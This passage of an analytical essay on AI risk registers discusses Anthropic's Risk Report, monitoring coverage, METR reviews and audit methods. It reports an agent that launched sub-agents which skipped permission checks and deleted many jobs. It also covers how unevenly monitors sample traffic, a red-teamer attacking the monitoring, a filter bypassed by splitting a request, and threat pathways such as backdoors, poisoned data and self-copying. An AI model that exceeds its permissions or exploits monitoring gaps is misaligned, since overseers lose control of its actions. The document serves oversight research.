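| **New chemical and biological weapons:** a better-resourced team creates one that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Three of the four ratings are higher than the ones Anthropic published in February. ai.rud.is reports only two increases and describes automated research as staying at "low", but Anthropic rated it "very low" in February.

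Anthropic revised the rating for known weapons after it discovered that its classifiers had been off on part of its traffic. It raised the misalignment rating as a precaution, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thinks its formal argument probably still supports "very low". Raising the rating seems right to me, because if incidents keep happening that an argument makes look unlikely, the argument may be missing something.

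The two reports are also harder to compare than the table suggests, because Anthropic rewrote its thresholds for automated research and new weapons as well as renaming the first risk. Mowshowitz points out that the revised weapons threshold depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help develop weapons. A register should record the date of any such change so that readers don't mistake it for a change in the level of risk.

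Hacking has no chapter or rating of its own, although incidents in cybersecurity tests changed the August report more than anything else did. Anthropic filed those incidents under misalignment, which covers a model that attacks someone without permission but not a criminal who uses a model to attack someone.

### The chain of claims behind one rating

The misalignment chapter has the most detailed argument. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

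Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some may be unknown but *pervasive*, meaning that it affects a broad range of situations and so ought to show up in tests. The rest may be unknown and *context-dependent*, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is:

probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that mitigations fail to prevent

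Most of the numbered claims in the August report fill in parts of this formula:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form (Claim 3) | Catastrophic harm is somewhat likely to be mitigated (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated (Claim 5) |

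The other three claims apply more widely. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning something harmful without any trace in their written reasoning. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways harm could happen, and Claim 8 is that the risk from people deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

This structure serves some of the same purposes as trace links. Claim 3, for example, rests on experience with earlier models, exercises with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. If researchers found a fault in those tests, a reader could see that it weakened Claim 3.

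However, the claims are not independent. Anthropic acknowledges that many would fail if Claim 1 were false. Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 6, because misalignment that is pervasive and unknown must have escaped detection, so mitigations are unlikely to have caught it. Tern 2's three layers of privacy protection had the same weakness.

For Claim 7, Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm, including hidden backdoors in code, poisoned training data for future models, and a model copying itself outside the company. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but doubts that ruling out these eight pathways is much evidence against one that nobody expected.

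### Monitoring evidence in the August report

Claim 5 depends partly on catching a model in the act. The argument, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that a model would have to think about a catastrophic action many times before succeeding, and monitors would notice at least once. How likely they are to notice depends on how much they read. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors cover internal traffic very unevenly:

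| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic in which models use tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Suppose a harmful plan leaves ten suspicious records, and a monitor recognises any that it reads. If the monitor samples 25% of records at random, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one of the ten (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At 0.2%, the chance is 2% (1 − 0.998¹⁰). The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise the misalignment rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

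In another incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to launch others that skipped permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and people discovered the incident because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, though monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

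The incident reports are the most useful part of the August document. Tern 2's developer can't act on a rating of "low", but after reading about the deleted jobs, it could check for old instructions that switch off permission checks.

### METR's criticism of the automated research rating

METR has reviewed the chapter on automated research in both reports. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the survey. METR accepted the rating only because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

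The August chapter raised a different problem. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a developer meets it when two things are true:

- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

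In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

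METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. The reviewers also think those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because its best estimate, 1.97, was below 2, but that gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, for October, METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. When an estimate is this close to a limit, a register should give the number and its range, because "not crossed" doesn't show how easily the answer could change.

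METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

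Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What system cards link and leave unlinked

Most developers publish nothing like a Risk Report, so outsiders depend mainly on system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed cards from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

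Each document had useful details that the others lacked. All three were weaker on sample test questions and on the exact conditions under which testers tried to get the model's best performance. Developers have a good reason to withhold dangerous questions, but withholding the conditions is harder to justify because readers need them to interpret a low score.

These documents usually connect a test result to a capability threshold, which determines the safeguards a model needs. They less often show which safeguard a developer changed because of a particular finding, or whether anyone then repeated the test. STREAM doesn't fill this gap because it is a standard for reporting tests, not fixes. Tern 2's developer could follow STREAM perfectly when describing its March biology tests without revealing that testers had bypassed the filter by splitting up a request (F1).

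The comparison covers only three documents, one subject and one kind of test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released several models since.

### Studies of commitments and disclosure

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in twelve safety frameworks against criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from practices that at least one competitor has already committed to.

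Two of the gaps matter particularly for registers. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and that search is how a register gains entries like the one missing for F3. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

The scores measure whether a company has made a written commitment, and a company may do more or less than it commits to. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and that their scoring is subjective. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they assessed.

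In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 probably had protections they hadn't described publicly, in which case the zeros measure disclosure more than security.

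The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) partly addresses this by adding a company survey to public evidence. The index grades companies from A+ to F in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Of the survey's 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing policies, six about outside safety testing before release, and three about internal use of models. A company can describe itself too favourably, but employees and journalists can check specific answers.

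### Whether outside findings lead to fixes

None of those studies followed individual findings to see what happened next. Stephen Casper and three colleagues did so in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published on 18 November 2026. They collected reports on advanced AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and narrowed them down in stages:

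| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

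A company counted as having responded only if it published a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did little more than companies with the results. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The study covers only findings that outsiders published, so it can't show how companies treat the results of their own red teams. Someone also had to judge which hazards were credible and which responses were proportionate. Companies had at most a few months to respond to findings from August 2026. Tern 2's developer allowed three months just for the lasting fix for F5, the leaked phone number.

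### Whether silence means inaction

The 86% figure may include problems that companies fixed without announcing it. Suppose a university had reported the phone-number leak and the developer had added its new filter (M5) within a week. The case would still count as having no response if the next system card mentioned only "improved privacy protections".

The figures leave a lot of room for this. Companies publicly responded to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. If they never announce a fix they haven't made, that 14% equals the share of findings they acted on multiplied by the share of those fixes that they published and attributed:

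| Share of fixes published and attributed | Share of findings acted on |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

Public evidence alone isn't enough to tell which row is closest to the truth. Developers can also have good reasons to stay silent. Details of a fix can help attackers find what it missed, and a new model may solve an old problem along with many others, so nobody can attribute the improvement to one report.

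Anthropic's August report describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has fixed some of them. The company leaves the monitoring's specific weaknesses out of the public version of the report to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is sensible, since a future model could learn from them how to avoid its monitors, but it also means outsiders can't tell which problems remain.

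Casper and colleagues claim that there is little public evidence of companies responding consistently to findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. The reply rebuts the broader claim that companies ignored 86% of the findings, but it doesn't address this narrower one. A company's private belief that it has fixed something is also not very strong evidence that it has, as Anthropic's eleven months of missing classifiers showed.

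AI developers could answer much of the criticism without revealing anything dangerous. Software makers routinely publish security notices that name the flaw, credit whoever reported it and list the fixed versions, but leave out the details of the attack. AI developers could publish a similar notice for each outside finding, with a status such as "fixed", "partly fixed" or "risk accepted".

### What happened to similar records in other industries

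Older industries have more experience with risk records that people fill in but don't use. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a *safety case*, which included a hazard log much like a risk register. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it handed over the work. People assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash.

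The many open entries in the log were a warning, and counting them would have taken a few minutes. Tern 2's developer can quite easily guard against missing a similar warning by reporting the number of open, unscored and overdue entries to the board along with the ratings.

The statistical evidence on surgical checklists is better, although a checklist is a simpler tool than a register. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted checklists and reported very high compliance with them. The death rate there went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

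The two studies aren't directly comparable. Ontario's death rate was already lower, and neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist. One common explanation for their different results is that the first eight hospitals trained their teams and adapted the list to local practice, while many in Ontario mainly had to report that they were using it. If that's right, the share of completed entries is a poor measure of whether a register works.

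In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that enterprise risk management had produced processes that were easy to audit but poorly represented how banks' risks depended on one another. AI developers could repeat this mistake, because a register can have the correct owner and date for every entry and still miss a flaw that appears in every product built on the same model.

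Accident investigation in the United States is more encouraging. The National Transportation Safety Board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must by law reply within 90 days to any it receives, and the board publicly tracks the response to each recommendation. Recipients have adopted roughly four in five. That is far above 14%, though the comparison favors the board because it issues recommendations after long investigations and counts those adopted years later. The obligation to reply is the useful part to copy. An AI developer with a 90-day deadline could still reject a finding, but it would have to give a reason.

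### Audits with access to internal records

Casper and colleagues recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, verification and follow-up, inspired by sectors such as transport, drugs and finance. In an earlier paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and a different group argued that auditors should be able to inspect a model's inner workings as well as question it, and should see documents such as the developer's methods and the findings of its internal evaluations. Those internal findings matter most for checking whether developers fix the problems they find.

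METR has a more specific plan. In METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation proposes working with developers to produce and share evidence on three subjects:

- **Alignment:** the developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment.
- **Control:** whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
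- **Research acceleration:** how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

An incident review of this kind would have been useful for the deleted jobs, because an outsider could have asked how many other employees the monitoring didn't cover.

The terms of access affect how much an outside review is worth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR saw more for its review of the research acceleration assessment, including extensive internal data and interviews with staff, but Anthropic redacted much of that evidence from what METR published.

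One way around this is to give the full version to someone with legal authority to read it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. In the EU, the AI Office can already request documents from providers of general-purpose models.

METR takes no payment for these assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Taking no payment protects its independence better than a fee would, but a company that dislikes a review can still decline the next one. A legal right of access would remove that pressure.

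Auditors also need valid tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing them and points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots that only answer questions. Such a test could miss what a model does as an agent with tools, and a developer might reasonably dispute a finding from a badly designed test.

An audit can check the register itself in both directions, a technique borrowed from accounting. An auditor of Tern 2 would choose some closed findings from the register and look for proof that the fix exists and that someone retested it. This finds fixes that were recorded but never made. The auditor would also choose some failures from the red team's raw test logs and check that each one reached the register. This finds missing entries, such as a leaked phone number that someone shared in a screenshot in a chat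 channel but nobody added to the register.

The samples don't need to be large. If an auditor picks 59 failures at random from the logs and finds all of them in the register, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the logged failures are missing from it (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The developer could publish that result without disclosing any attacks, but it would be reliable only if the auditor chose the sample and the developer hadn't removed anything from the logs.
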